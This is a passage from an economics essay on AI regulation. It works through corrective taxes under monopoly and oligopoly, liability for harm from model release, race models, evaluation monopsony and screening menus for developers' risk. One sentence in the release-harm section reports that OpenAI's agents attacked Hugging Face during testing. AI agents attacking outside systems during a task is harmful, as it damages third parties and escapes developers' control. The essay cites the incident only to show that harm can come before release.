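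In general, the loss on the other units is P/|e|, where e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by 1%. (It is negative, so the bars remove the minus sign.) The monopolist stops selling more when its extra revenue equals its cost:

P − P/|e| = c + t

Society still wants P = c + h. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the corrected tax:

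t = h − P/|e|

Both P and e have to be the values at the best quantity for society.

Without a tax, the monopolist sells 40 units at a price of 60. If the harm is 30 per unit, the socially optimal output is 50 units at a price of 50. Demand there has an elasticity of 1, so P/|e| is 50 and the tax is 30 − 50 = −20, which means the government should pay the monopolist 20 for each unit it sells. If the harm is 60 per unit, the optimal output is only 20 units at a price of 80. The elasticity is now 4, so P/|e| is 20 and the tax is 60 − 20 = 40.

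James Buchanan warned in 1969 that a tax equal to the harm was suitable only in "situations of competition", because it could make a monopoly's customers lose more than everyone else gained. *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly* (Barnett, 1980) worked out the corrected tax. The table shows each policy's net gain to society in the example, which is what customers think the service is worth minus the cost of supplying it and the harm. Tax payments cancel out because the government gains what the developer loses.

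| Harm per unit | Net gain with no tax | Net gain with tax equal to harm | Corrected tax | Net gain with corrected tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,200 | 938 | −20 (a subsidy) | 1,250 |
| 60 | 0 | 150 | 40 | 200 |

When the harm is 30, the example supports Buchanan's warning, since a tax equal to the harm reduces the net gain from 1,200 to 938. When the harm is 60, a tax equal to the harm is too high but still much better than no tax. The two policies give the same net gain when the harm is about 53.

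The subsidy would raise society's net gain by 50, but the government would have to pay the monopolist 1,000 (20 for each of 50 units). If collecting that money through other taxes wasted even 6% of it, the loss would exceed the gain. A sensible government would therefore leave output alone when the harm is 30 and look for other ways to reduce the harm.

A regulator also cannot set the tax by subtracting the developer's current margin from the harm, because the margin changes once the tax changes how much the developer sells. The monopolist's margin is 40 (a price of 60 minus a cost of 20), so subtracting it gives a subsidy of 10 when the harm is 30 and a tax of 20 when the harm is 60, and both are wrong. The regulator has to estimate demand at a quantity that nobody may ever have observed.

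### What happens with several developers

Suppose that n equal developers each decide how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each developer has only 1/n of the market, so it bears only 1/n of the loss when the price falls. The discount shrinks accordingly:

t = h − P/(n|e|)

With four developers, the tax is 17.5 when the harm is 30 and 55 when the harm is 60.

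Ignoring the discount would be a fairly small mistake for a regulator. In this example, with n developers, a tax equal to the harm loses 1/(n + 1)² of the largest possible net gain, which is 25% with one developer, 11% with two and 4% with four. Uncertainty about the harm is likely to matter much more, especially because the developer usually knows more about it than the regulator does.

The right tax depends on how firms compete as well as how many there are. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys models in which firms choose quantities, set prices for identical products, or set prices for products that differ. Two firms that sell identical products and compete on price can drive the price down to their cost, which removes the case for a tax discount. Frontier models are not identical, so the right discount for AI developers is probably between zero and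 the discount for a monopolist.

The discount also assumes that a developer charges everyone a single price per unit. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model an AI supplier that charges businesses both for access and for use. If all customers in the earlier example were alike, a monopolist could charge 20 per unit for use, sell 80 units, and collect the customers' remaining gain of 3,200 through access fees. It would then have no reason to restrict sales, so the tax should equal the full harm. But access fees can keep small businesses from adopting AI, and Athey and Scott Morton find that a cap on one fee leads the supplier to raise the other.

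Differences in safety between developers can even justify a tax above the harm. Simpson's *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly* shows that a higher tax can help by moving sales to the more efficient of two firms. Suppose two developers both have a supply cost of 20 per unit, but the first does no harm and the second does 18 of harm per unit. If the tax equals the harm, the safer developer sells about 33 units and the riskier one about 15. If the tax on the riskier developer rises to 28 per unit, they sell 36 and 8, and society is slightly better off. The improvement is well under 1%, so it is a reason to be wary of large tax discounts but only a weak reason for high taxes.

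The safer developer would prefer a charge of 40, which drives its rival out of the market. Simpson shows that at most one of two such firms can profit from a higher tax. A developer that campaigns for a charge on AI harm may therefore expect the charge to hurt a rival more. A regulator can learn something from the campaign about which developer is safer, or at least which one thinks it is, but the developer will usually ask for too high a charge.

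So far the number of developers has been fixed. *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* finds that the best tax may exceed the harm if firms can enter or leave the market. One reason is that each entrant pays its own fixed costs. Suppose the service does no harm and training a model costs 256. Four equal developers would each earn 256 from sales and break even. Society would be 284 better off with two, because the lower prices from adding the other two are worth less than their training costs.

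A high tax would discourage the extra developers, but it would also raise prices. The same study finds that a licence fee combined with a tax set below the harm can work better. The example leaves out the value of having different models to choose from, which could easily justify some duplicated training. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, raised a related problem that applies even to firms that take prices as given. Simpson describes their remedy as a tax combined with subsidies.

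### When care reduces the harm

In the examples so far, a developer can reduce harm only by selling less. In reality, it can also improve its safeguards, monitor misuse or test for longer.

In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott gives the example of a factory whose smoke harms a nearby business, and argues that the tax should generally fall on the smoke and not on the factory's product. For AI, this means that a charge for the harm requests do gives a developer a reason to make them safer, which a tax on sales, such as a charge per request, does not.

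Suppose the monopolist can spend 5 per unit on safeguards that reduce the harm from 30 to 15. Spending 5 to prevent 15 of harm is worthwhile, and a unit then costs society 20 + 5 + 15 = 40, so the best quantity rises to 60. But customers won't pay to protect bystanders, so the developer will add the safeguards only if some rule makes doing so profitable.

| Rule | Safeguards | Units sold | Net gain |
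|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | No | 40 | 1,200 |
| Tax of 30 on every unit sold | No | 25 | 938 |
| Charge for all the harm | Yes | 30 | 1,350 |
| Charge only for harm above 15 per unit | Yes | 37.5 | 1,547 |
| Charge for all the harm, plus a subsidy of 60 per unit | Yes | 60 | 1,800 |

Full liability leads the developer to install the right safeguards, but it adds 20 to the cost of each unit (5 for safeguards and 15 for the remaining harm). As a monopolist, the developer then cuts its sales from 40 units to 30, although the socially optimal number is 60.

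Giving the developer a discount on the harm it pays for would increase sales but could lead it to drop its safeguards. If it pays for half the harm, the safeguards save it 7.5 per unit and cost 5, so it still installs them, and the net gain rises to about 1,455. If it pays for only a quarter, the safeguards save it 3.75 per unit, so it drops them, and the net gain falls to about 1,155, less than with no charge at all. A regulator that set the discount somewhat wrong could lose most of the policy's benefit.

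Charging only for harm above a benchmark avoids this risk. A developer would pay 15 per unit if it skipped the safeguards, so it prefers to spend the 5 to install them. It then owes nothing, and its sales fall only to 37.5. A rule requiring the safeguards would have the same result. Under either approach, the regulator has to know what a careful developer can achieve, whereas a full charge for harm requires it to measure only the harm that occurred.

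The last row of the table shows the best possible outcome, but no government is likely to choose it. The developer would sell each unit for 40 and receive another 60 from taxpayers.

### When training or releasing a model does the harm

Some harm doesn't depend on how much a developer sells. If a company publishes a model's weights and someone uses them to make a weapon, the harm is the same however many paying customers the company has. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

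When the harm comes from the release itself, the per-unit discount is irrelevant, because the charge doesn't have to affect the price. Suppose that releasing the model does 750 of harm, however many units are sold. A single charge of 750 leaves the monopolist with 850 of its 1,600 profit, so it still releases the model and sells 40 units. The government could collect the same 750 with a tax of 30 per unit, but sales would fall to 25 units, leaving society about 712 worse off without reducing the harm from the release.

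Another problem is that the developer doesn't receive all the benefit of releasing the model. In the example, it earns 1,600 and its customers gain another 800, because many of them would have paid more than the price. The release is therefore worthwhile if it does less than 2,400 of harm, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm will release the model only if the harm is below 1,600.

| Harm from release | Is release worthwhile? | With full liability | With no liability |
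|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Yes | Releases | Releases |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Yes | Does not release | Releases |
| Above 2,400 | No | Does not release | Releases |

Full liability blocks some worthwhile releases, but the most society can lose this way is a release worth almost 800. Having no liability permits every release, however dangerous, so the possible loss has no limit. If the release does 50,000 of harm, the developer still earns its 1,600, and society loses a net 47,600.

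In principle, the charge could equal the harm minus the customers' gain of 800. The developer would then release the model whenever the harm was below 2,400, which is when release benefits society overall. With harm of 2,000, for example, it would pay 1,200 and keep 400. But someone would have to estimate what customers gain from a model they haven't yet used, and the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

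The case for such a discount is weaker if the developer captures most of its customers' gain through access fees or individually negotiated contracts. It can disappear if the new model mainly takes business from rivals. Suppose that 1,100 of the developer's 1,600 profit comes at the expense of other developers, and that customers gain only 200 compared with the models they already had. The release is then worth 700 to society before counting the harm. A developer with full liability would still release the model if the harm were anywhere up to 1,600, so the charge should be higher than the harm to prevent releases that do more than 700 of harm. This is a realistic concern because frontier developers often overtake one another.

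A judgment-proof developer, one whose assets can't cover the harm it might cause, gets an unintended discount on that harm. If a release has a 2% chance of causing 1 million of harm and the developer has assets of 50,000, it expects to pay 1,000 for an expected harm of 20,000. It therefore releases the model at a discount of 95%, and the discount grows with the size of the possible disaster. For harm far beyond the developer's assets, a government needs some control over the release itself, or a charge that it collects in advance.

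A charge that applies only on release would encourage a developer to keep a dangerous model for internal use. To cover harm from training or testing, the charge has to apply to those activities even if the model is never released.

### Second best

Economists call a policy "second best" if it is the best available while some other market failure remains. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one of the conditions for an efficient market fails, meeting all the others may no longer be desirable. In the example of the monopolist with a harm of 30, a tax equal to the harm makes the outcome worse, although the same tax would be right in an otherwise efficient market.

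Removing market power without taxing the harm can also make the outcome worse, because the monopolist's high price limits sales, as a tax would. If the government broke the monopolist into many price-taking firms, sales would rise from 40 units to 80. With a harm of 30 per unit, the net gain would fall from 1,200 to 800. With a harm of 60 per unit, it would fall from zero to a loss of 1,600.

In general, a government needs as many policies as there are problems to correct. With one tax, it has to compromise between too much harm and too few sales. It can address each problem separately by combining a charge on harm with a subsidy for sales, as in the last row of the safeguards table. Competition policy could partly replace the subsidy without paying the developer, and the tax could then stay closer to the full harm.

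The correct tax also depends on the market power of the developer's suppliers. Vipra and Korinek cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. If 5 of the developer's supply cost of 20 is really Nvidia's profit margin, the true cost to society is 15. With a harm of 30, the best quantity rises from 50 to 55, and the correct subsidy for a monopoly developer rises from 20 to 30. To set the exact second-best tax, a regulator would have to account for market power throughout the supply chain.

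Simpson concludes that a tax equal to the harm may be the best choice in practice, because the ideal tax can be higher or lower depending on assumptions about the market, and a regulator can rarely tell which assumptions apply. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the benefits of such a tax would probably far exceed the losses from market power. The four-developer example supports their argument, but the monopoly example with a harm of 30 does not, so the question has to be settled industry by industry.

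### Evidence from the cement industry

American cement makers emit a lot of carbon dioxide, and only a few compete in each region. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) estimates how much a carbon tax would worsen market power in this industry. In the model, firms decide whether to enter or leave a regional market, how much capacity to build and how much cement to sell. The researchers fitted the model to industry data and then simulated several policies, so the results are predictions about taxes that had not been imposed.

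*Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, the study's summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that charging firms for the full harm would leave society worse off if a ton of carbon dioxide did less than $40 of harm. At $30 of harm per ton, the loss would be $18 billion. Part of the loss comes from market power and the rest from leakage, as customers switch to imported cement whose makers emit just as much but do not pay the tax.

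Imports hardly reach inland markets, so the results there isolate the effect of market power. If the harm is $45 per ton, the best inland tax is $15, two thirds less than the harm. On the coast, where imports matter, the best tax is $5. It rises to $25 if the government also taxes the carbon in imports. That is higher than the inland tax because coastal markets are more competitive.

Much of the damage takes years to appear. In a 2013 version of the study, Fowlie and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one in which firms could not change their capacity. At a carbon price of $21, the simpler model predicted a negligible loss, while the full model predicted a loss of more than $1 billion. In the full model, the tax led firms to invest less or close, which left the survivors with more market power.

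Policies that returned some of the money to firms in proportion to output did much better than a plain tax. A firm still paid for each ton it emitted, but it got some money back for each ton of cement it made, so it had less reason to cut production. This resembles charging an AI developer only for harm above a benchmark.

The cement figures are a poor guide to the size of a discount for AI. In the simulations, emissions mostly rise and fall with production, so the tax works largely by reducing output. Buchanan's objection is strongest in that case. With AI, harm from training or release doesn't depend on output, and developers can often reduce harm through better safeguards. A discount of two thirds might remove their reason to install those safeguards.

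The warning about leakage is more useful. If only one country charged developers for harm, customers there could switch to foreign models that were just as dangerous. A charge on every AI service sold in the country, wherever its developer operates, would work like the tax on imported cement. But a business could still avoid the charge by downloading a foreign model and running it on its own computers.

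## Does having few, powerful developers make oversight easier or harder?

An agency with 40 inspectors can assign eight to each of five developers, but fewer than one to each of fifty. Concentration may also improve safety directly, because a developer with wide profit margins can afford more testing, and one without close rivals loses less business when it delays a release to finish the tests.

But large developers are harder to confront. If one company serves a third of all customers, an order to stop selling its model disrupts a third of the market, so officials will hesitate to issue it. An evaluator with only five possible clients has a strong financial reason not to offend any of them. Lawmakers hear from the same few companies whenever they draft a rule, and inspectors have few other developers to compare each one with.

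Some of this influence comes from size rather than pricing power. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1% as profit because competition is fierce. Such companies could hardly raise their prices, yet Goldstein and Salib describe them as "immensely powerful". More competition would not necessarily reduce their influence over lawmakers.

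### Which customers a monopolist listens to

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence showed that a monopolist chooses its product's quality to suit the marginal buyer, the customer closest to not buying. Because every customer gets the same quality, society would do better if the monopolist considered the average buyer instead.

Suppose that safety is the quality in question, and that a developer has three possible customers and must charge them all the same price.

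| Customer | Value of the model | Extra value if the developer tests it further |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100 | 30 |
| Bank | 85 | 15 |
| Marketing agency | 70 | 3 |

The developer earns most by charging 70 and selling to all three customers, ignoring the cost of serving them. Further testing would cost 24 and be worth 48 to the customers combined, so it is worthwhile. But the agency will pay only 3 more for a better-tested model, so the developer can raise its price only to 73 without losing that customer. The developer skips the testing because the higher price would bring in only an extra 9.

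The result changes if the hospital is the hesitant customer. Suppose it values the untested model at 70 and the agency values it at 100. Testing raises the hospital's value to 100, so the developer can charge everyone 100 and earn an extra 90. The developer would pay for testing even if it cost 60, more than the 48 that testing is worth to customers.

Market power can lead to too little safety or too much, depending on what customers who are hesitant to buy care about. Large firms that delay adopting AI because they can't gauge the risk push a developer toward more testing. But none of these customers pays to protect bystanders.

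A price cap would remove the reward for testing in both cases. If a regulator fixed the price at 70, all three customers would buy the model anyway, and the developer would earn nothing extra by making it safer. A government that caps prices would therefore need to set a safety standard too.

### When safer products win customers

Like Spence, Tsoy (2026) studies a single seller in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, but adds competition among the businesses that buy from it. An AI developer sells a model to several businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

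The developer first decides how much safety training to pay for. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies can add their own training before they compete for customers. More training reduces mistakes, with diminishing returns.

Tsoy assumes that each agency bears the cost of its own chatbot's mistakes, through a damaged reputation or fines. An agency with a safer chatbot therefore has lower costs and can take customers from the others. By Tsoy's formulas, an agency's gain from a small cut in its own costs, divided by the whole industry's gain from the same cut, is

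(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With four agencies and γ = 0.8, the ratio is 3, so two thirds of what an agency gains comes out of its rivals' profits. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than they would if they set their spending together to maximise the industry's profit.

Adding agencies doesn't always make chatbots safer, however. Each new agency leaves the others with fewer sales, so they gain less from preventing mistakes, and total safety training falls at first. Once there are enough agencies, the developer's own safety training benefits so many customers that the developer takes over the work, and the total rises again.

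The developer may still spend too little on safety training because it has to share the benefit. Suppose $10 million of training would save the agencies $15 million, and the developer can negotiate higher fees worth half of that. It would spend $10 million to earn $7.5 million, so it doesn't pay for the training, although the agencies would gain by covering the whole cost together. Tsoy finds that auditing the developer or subsidising its training could help. In this model, unlike Laufer and colleagues', a minimum standard never reduces total safety training, but a strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

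### When the fastest developer wins

Tsoy's model has only one developer and leaves out catastrophic risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model several developers racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays its arrival.

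They compare industries with the same total resources but different numbers of developers. When there are more developers, the industry puts more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The comparison leaves out that a real newcomer might bring its own investors and add to the total.

Above a critical number of developers, they all race to build AGI even though each expects a net loss from reaching it. Suppose, for illustration, that winning without a catastrophe is worth 100, that a catastrophe is worth −100 to every developer, and that the winner's system has a 60% chance of causing one. The winner expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every developer would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a developer that drops out and lets a rival win expects −60, so it does better by racing as long as another developer is racing.

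Below the critical number of developers, giving each one more resources may improve safety because they can fund safety work alongside faster development, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. Above that number, extra resources have the opposite effect. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones. A cautious public project might also help, as might a way for one developer to commit credibly to going slower, because its rivals would respond by slowing down.

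In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger also arises only with at least two competitors, but additional ones make the contest less reckless. The two models therefore differ on whether a fifth developer makes things worse. In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor determines which levels of activity are stable, which would be a reason for inspectors to concentrate on that company.

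### When computing becomes more expensive

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing power affects safety. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, which eliminates the prize and harms everyone.

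They assume that performance p and safety s depend on computing as follows:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productively the developer uses each. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ determines how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises. The odds that the developer avoids a disaster are s, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

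If the developers are identical, more expensive computing improves safety only when θ exceeds α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If a fall in price leads a developer to use four times as much computing for both safety and performance, its performance doubles. If θ is 2, its safety odds halve from 9 to 4.5, and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90% to about 82%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 93%. A chip maker that charged high prices could therefore make AI safer without meaning to, if safety becomes difficult enough as models improve.

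Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can focus on safety instead of performance. A smaller subsidy can raise the chance of disaster by intensifying the race. Even subsidizing a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival can backfire, because the rival may cut corners on safety to keep up.

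These findings come from solving the model for many sets of parameter values rather than from a proof, and developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race. The findings also depend on the favoured developer caring only about winning. If it valued capability for its own sake, it might keep spending on performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

### Why the models disagree

Competition increases safety spending in Tsoy's model because each agency bears the losses from its own mistakes and can win customers by preventing them. In the two race models, the prize goes to the fastest or most capable developer, and a disaster hurts every developer, whoever caused it. A developer that takes more care therefore bears the full burden of its caution but shares the benefit with its rivals.

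Both accounts could be true of the same company. A developer may work hard to stop its model from giving bad legal advice, because customers would otherwise leave, but neglect to test whether the model helps with pathogens, because few customers would notice the omission. Overseers can therefore be most useful by checking for dangers that customers don't notice.

The race models also give different reasons why extra resources might reduce safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the direction of the effect depends on the number of developers, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' model it depends on θ, even with only two developers. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, but that is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. A government that wants to tax or subsidise computing on safety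 grounds would need a better estimate of θ.

### Can a few rivals hold one another back?

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

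If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, they hold back out of self-interest, without government intervention. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain but does not guarantee it.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to keep to an understanding that they will show restraint. A company that can hide a new model for six months can build a six-month lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break the understanding than if the rival would find out within a week. Developers therefore have their own reason to want disclosure about internal models. This two-company analysis cannot show how many developers would be too many for restraint to hold, but it suggests that having few is not enough if they cannot see what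 their rivals have built.

Competition can make a company delay releasing AI as well as rush it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first leads companies to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, in which case too few enter the market. "Too early" and "too few" are relative to the choices that would maximise the companies' joint profit, which leaves out harm to bystanders.

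### When a few developers buy most evaluations

Frontier developers buy most private evaluations of their models, so they have power as buyers as well as sellers. In the extreme case, called a monopsony, a single dominant buyer can keep the price down by buying less.

Suppose that each evaluation is worth $100,000 to developers. Some evaluators have higher costs than others, so attracting Q evaluations a year requires a price, in thousands of dollars, of

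w = 20 + 2Q

If many small developers compete for evaluators, they bid the price up to 100 and buy 40 evaluations. A single developer buys only 20 and pays 60 for each. A 21st would cost it 62 and would also raise the price of the other 20 by 2 each, or 40 in total. The extra cost of 102 is more than the evaluation is worth to it.

In general, a single buyer stops when

v = w + w/ε

where v is the value of one more evaluation to the buyer and ε is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. At 20 evaluations, ε is 1.5, so w/ε is 40 and the right side adds up to 100.

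Pooling the money changes this result only if the fund's aims differ from the developers'. Suppose each evaluation is also worth $60,000 to the public, a benefit the developers ignore.

| Who buys | Evaluations a year | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| Many small developers | 40 | $100,000 |
| Four equal developers, each deciding alone | 32 | $84,000 |
| One developer, or a fund that serves only developers | 20 | $60,000 |
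| A fund that serves the public | 70 | $160,000 |

A fund that developers controlled would be the only buyer and could buy fewer evaluations than the developers would separately. A fund that served the public would count the full $160,000 value of each evaluation and would not buy fewer to keep evaluators' fees low. This fund would cost $11.2 million a year, about four times what the four developers would spend. A minimum fee is a cheaper partial remedy. With a minimum of $90,000, a single developer would buy 35 evaluations, because buying more, up to that number, would not raise the fee for the others.

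With four developers, the result in this example is fairly close to the competitive one. But an evaluator that has spent a year learning one company's systems may have no other buyer for that knowledge.

A dominant buyer can also dictate terms, by the same logic as Spence's result but applied to a buyer instead of a seller. It needs to offer only what the evaluator closest to refusing will accept, even if the others care much more about being free to publish.

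The monopsony model fits some evaluators better than others, because METR charges nothing and governments run their own tests. Evaluators compete with developers for the same small pool of researchers, so they cannot cut pay much when fees are low. Low fees therefore likely lead to fewer evaluators. Most contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how far fees fall below what the work is worth.

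### Rules that hurt rivals more

Large developers can also gain from regulation that costs them money. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too.

In the market from the tax examples, the price is 100 − Q and each unit costs 20 to supply. One developer earns 1,600, while two equal developers earn about 711 each. If a newcomer must spend 700 on training and the established developer has already paid for its own, the newcomer enters because it would make a profit of about 11. If a safety rule then adds a cost of 50 for each developer, the newcomer stays out and the established developer earns 1,550, more than twice what it would earn without the rule. Customers pay 60 per unit instead of about 47.

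A developer could also want the rule because it believes the rule will prevent harm, or because it wants to escape a race. UChicago Harris suggests that wanting to escape a race may explain why some AI leaders call for stronger regulation while investing billions in development.

When a developer supports a rule, the best clue to its motive is which companies the rule would bind. A developer that wants to escape a race needs to restrain its strongest rivals and has no reason to burden small companies, while one that wants to keep newcomers out needs a rule with fixed costs that small companies cannot afford. The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on large developers, so support for it is weak evidence of a plan to exclude start-ups.

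A government could test whether a company's support for a rule is sincere by offering to cover small companies' compliance costs. A company that cares about safety, or wants relief from the race, should have no objection, while one that hoped to exclude newcomers should lose interest. Once several developers are publicly traded, share prices could also help reveal what a rule is expected to do. If all the developers' shares rose when a rule was announced, investors probably expected it to ease the race. If only the sponsor's shares rose and its rivals' fell, investors probably expected the sponsor to gain business from its rivals, though that could also be because the rivals' products were more dangerous.

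The same reasoning applies to the September 2026 calls for a slower pace, which some critics suspect of protecting the leading companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of restraint, the leader eventually pauses while its rival catches up. A leader that asks for such a pause is giving up an advantage, so its request is stronger evidence of sincerity than a request for everyone to slow down equally, which would preserve its lead.

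### The case for leaving market power alone

Goldstein and Salib do not think AI is a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several. But they suggest that even if developers gained market power, the best response might be to do nothing about it for now. They are answering the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who propose remedies such as regulating AI companies like utilities, financing competitors or building a public alternative.

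One defence of market power is that it pays for innovation. This argument draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them trying but not so much that they can't profit from success. Suppose that a frontier model costs $1 billion to train and earns $250 million a month until rivals match it. A six-month lead would earn the developer $1.5 billion, which makes the model worth training, but a three-month lead would earn only $750 million, so no developer would train it.

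Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be close to the best balance. A few companies compete at the frontier, and others soon offer similar models at low prices or for free. Goldstein and Salib particularly oppose utility-style regulation of prices and quality, because even experts cannot predict which research will succeed, and many companies need to be free to try different approaches. Spence's result is another reason for caution about price caps.

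This defence counts cheaper and better models as benefits but leaves out harm to bystanders. The profits that pay for frontier training also give developers a reason to race. If rivals will catch up on the same date either way, a developer with a six-month lead gives up $250 million by spending one more month on testing. Narechania and Sitaraman's side also argues that if governments wait until a monopoly has formed, the monopoly will be better able to resist regulation.

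Competitors that catch up quickly also limit how long concentration helps overseers. If freely downloadable models match the most advanced models after six months, a handful of companies control a dangerous new capability for only six months. Software makers could use that time to fix flaws, and governments could use it to prepare, but only if they learn of the capability soon after the developer does.

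Breaking up the leading developers would not lengthen that period, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it would intensify the race. Goldstein and Salib's argument is about remedies for monopoly, so a government could accept it and still impose strict safety and disclosure rules on existing developers.

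## Can rules make a better-informed developer tell the truth?

A regulator needs to estimate each developer's risk to decide which developers to inspect or how much to charge them for that risk. The developer usually has the best estimate, but if reporting a high risk leads to an inspection, every developer will report a low one, so asking achieves little. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which people who know more than the rule-maker benefit from acting on what they know.

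### Letting developers choose

Suppose a regulator offers each developer two options. The developer can pay $5 million for an inspection that prevents accidents, or refuse the inspection and pay $100 million if its model causes a serious accident. A developer with a 1% risk of an accident expects to pay $1 million if it refuses, so it refuses. A developer with a 10% risk expects to pay $10 million, so it takes the inspection. The regulator knows neither figure, but it can learn from each choice whether the developer puts its own risk above or below 5%, a method economists call screening.

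Screening can avoid many inspections. If eight developers have a 1% risk and two have a 10% risk, inspecting all ten costs $50 million. With the menu, only the two higher-risk developers pay for inspections, which cost $10 million in total.

The regulator can learn more about developers' risks by offering more options. For example, it could add a light inspection that costs $2 million and reduces the charge for an accident to $40 million. Developers with an accident risk below about 3.3% would still refuse any inspection, those between 3.3% and 7.5% would choose the light one, and those above 7.5% would choose the full one.

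The charge has to match the harm an accident would do. If an accident does $100 million of damage, a full inspection is worth its cost only when the risk is above 5%, the same level at which the two-option menu divides developers. If an accident does $1 billion of damage, an inspection is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.5%, so a charge of $100 million would leave every developer whose risk is between 0.5% and 5% uninspected.

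The regulator could also get these results by asking developers to report their risk. It would announce in advance that developers reporting a risk above 5% must pay for an inspection, and that the others will face the charge. An honest report would then cost a developer the least. Under the revelation principle, a general result from the 1970s, a regulator can achieve anything by asking directly that it can achieve with a menu, as long as the rules make honesty the best choice.

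A duty to publish a safety report doesn't separate developers as the menu does, because a risky developer can write a reassuring report about as easily as a careful one. Both will write one, so the reports won't help the regulator tell them apart. The menu works because refusing an inspection hurts the riskier developer more.

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, also treats asymmetric information as the basic problem, because companies that know things a regulator can't see behave strategically. Fryer calls the existing AI rules, which include New York's RAISE Act, "vast, fragmented and largely incoherent". He thinks the harm these rules cause may exceed the harm they fail to prevent. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that produced more meritocratic results than human judgment alone, because the legal risk wasn't worth it.

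Fryer doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. But a rule that costs a good product as much as a bad one can drive the good one away. The menu reduces this danger by giving safe developers a cheap option.

### Where the menu breaks

The menu relies on developers knowing their own risk, being able to pay the charge, and expecting investigators to trace an accident back to them. The table shows what happens to a developer with a true risk of 10% when one of these assumptions fails.

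| Situation | Expected cost of refusing inspection | Takes the inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | $10 million | Yes |
| It believes its risk is 2% | $2 million | No |
| It has assets of only $30 million | $3 million | No |
| Investigators can trace only 30% of accidents | $3 million | No |

The shortage of assets is the easiest problem to fix. Before a developer may refuse the inspection, the regulator can require it to show that it could pay the charge, for instance by setting money aside.

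If investigators can trace only 30% of accidents, the regulator can raise the charge to $333 million, so that the developer again expects to pay $10 million. But a developer can make accidents harder to trace by keeping poor records. If this reduced the share traced to 10%, the developer would expect to pay only $3.3 million, even at the higher charge. The regulator would therefore need a separate rule on record-keeping.

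Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with. A developer that believes its risk is 2% will take the inspection if the charge is above $250 million. If it instead believes its risk is 0.1%, the charge has to be above $5 billion. At that charge, a developer that correctly puts its risk at 0.2% also takes the inspection, so the menu no longer separates safe developers from risky ones. No charge will persuade a developer that is certain its model is harmless to take the inspection.

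### When the developer honestly disagrees

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026; preprint, latest version May 2026) starts with a developer that is sincerely more optimistic than society about the harm its product will do. The regulator can't see how optimistic the developer is.

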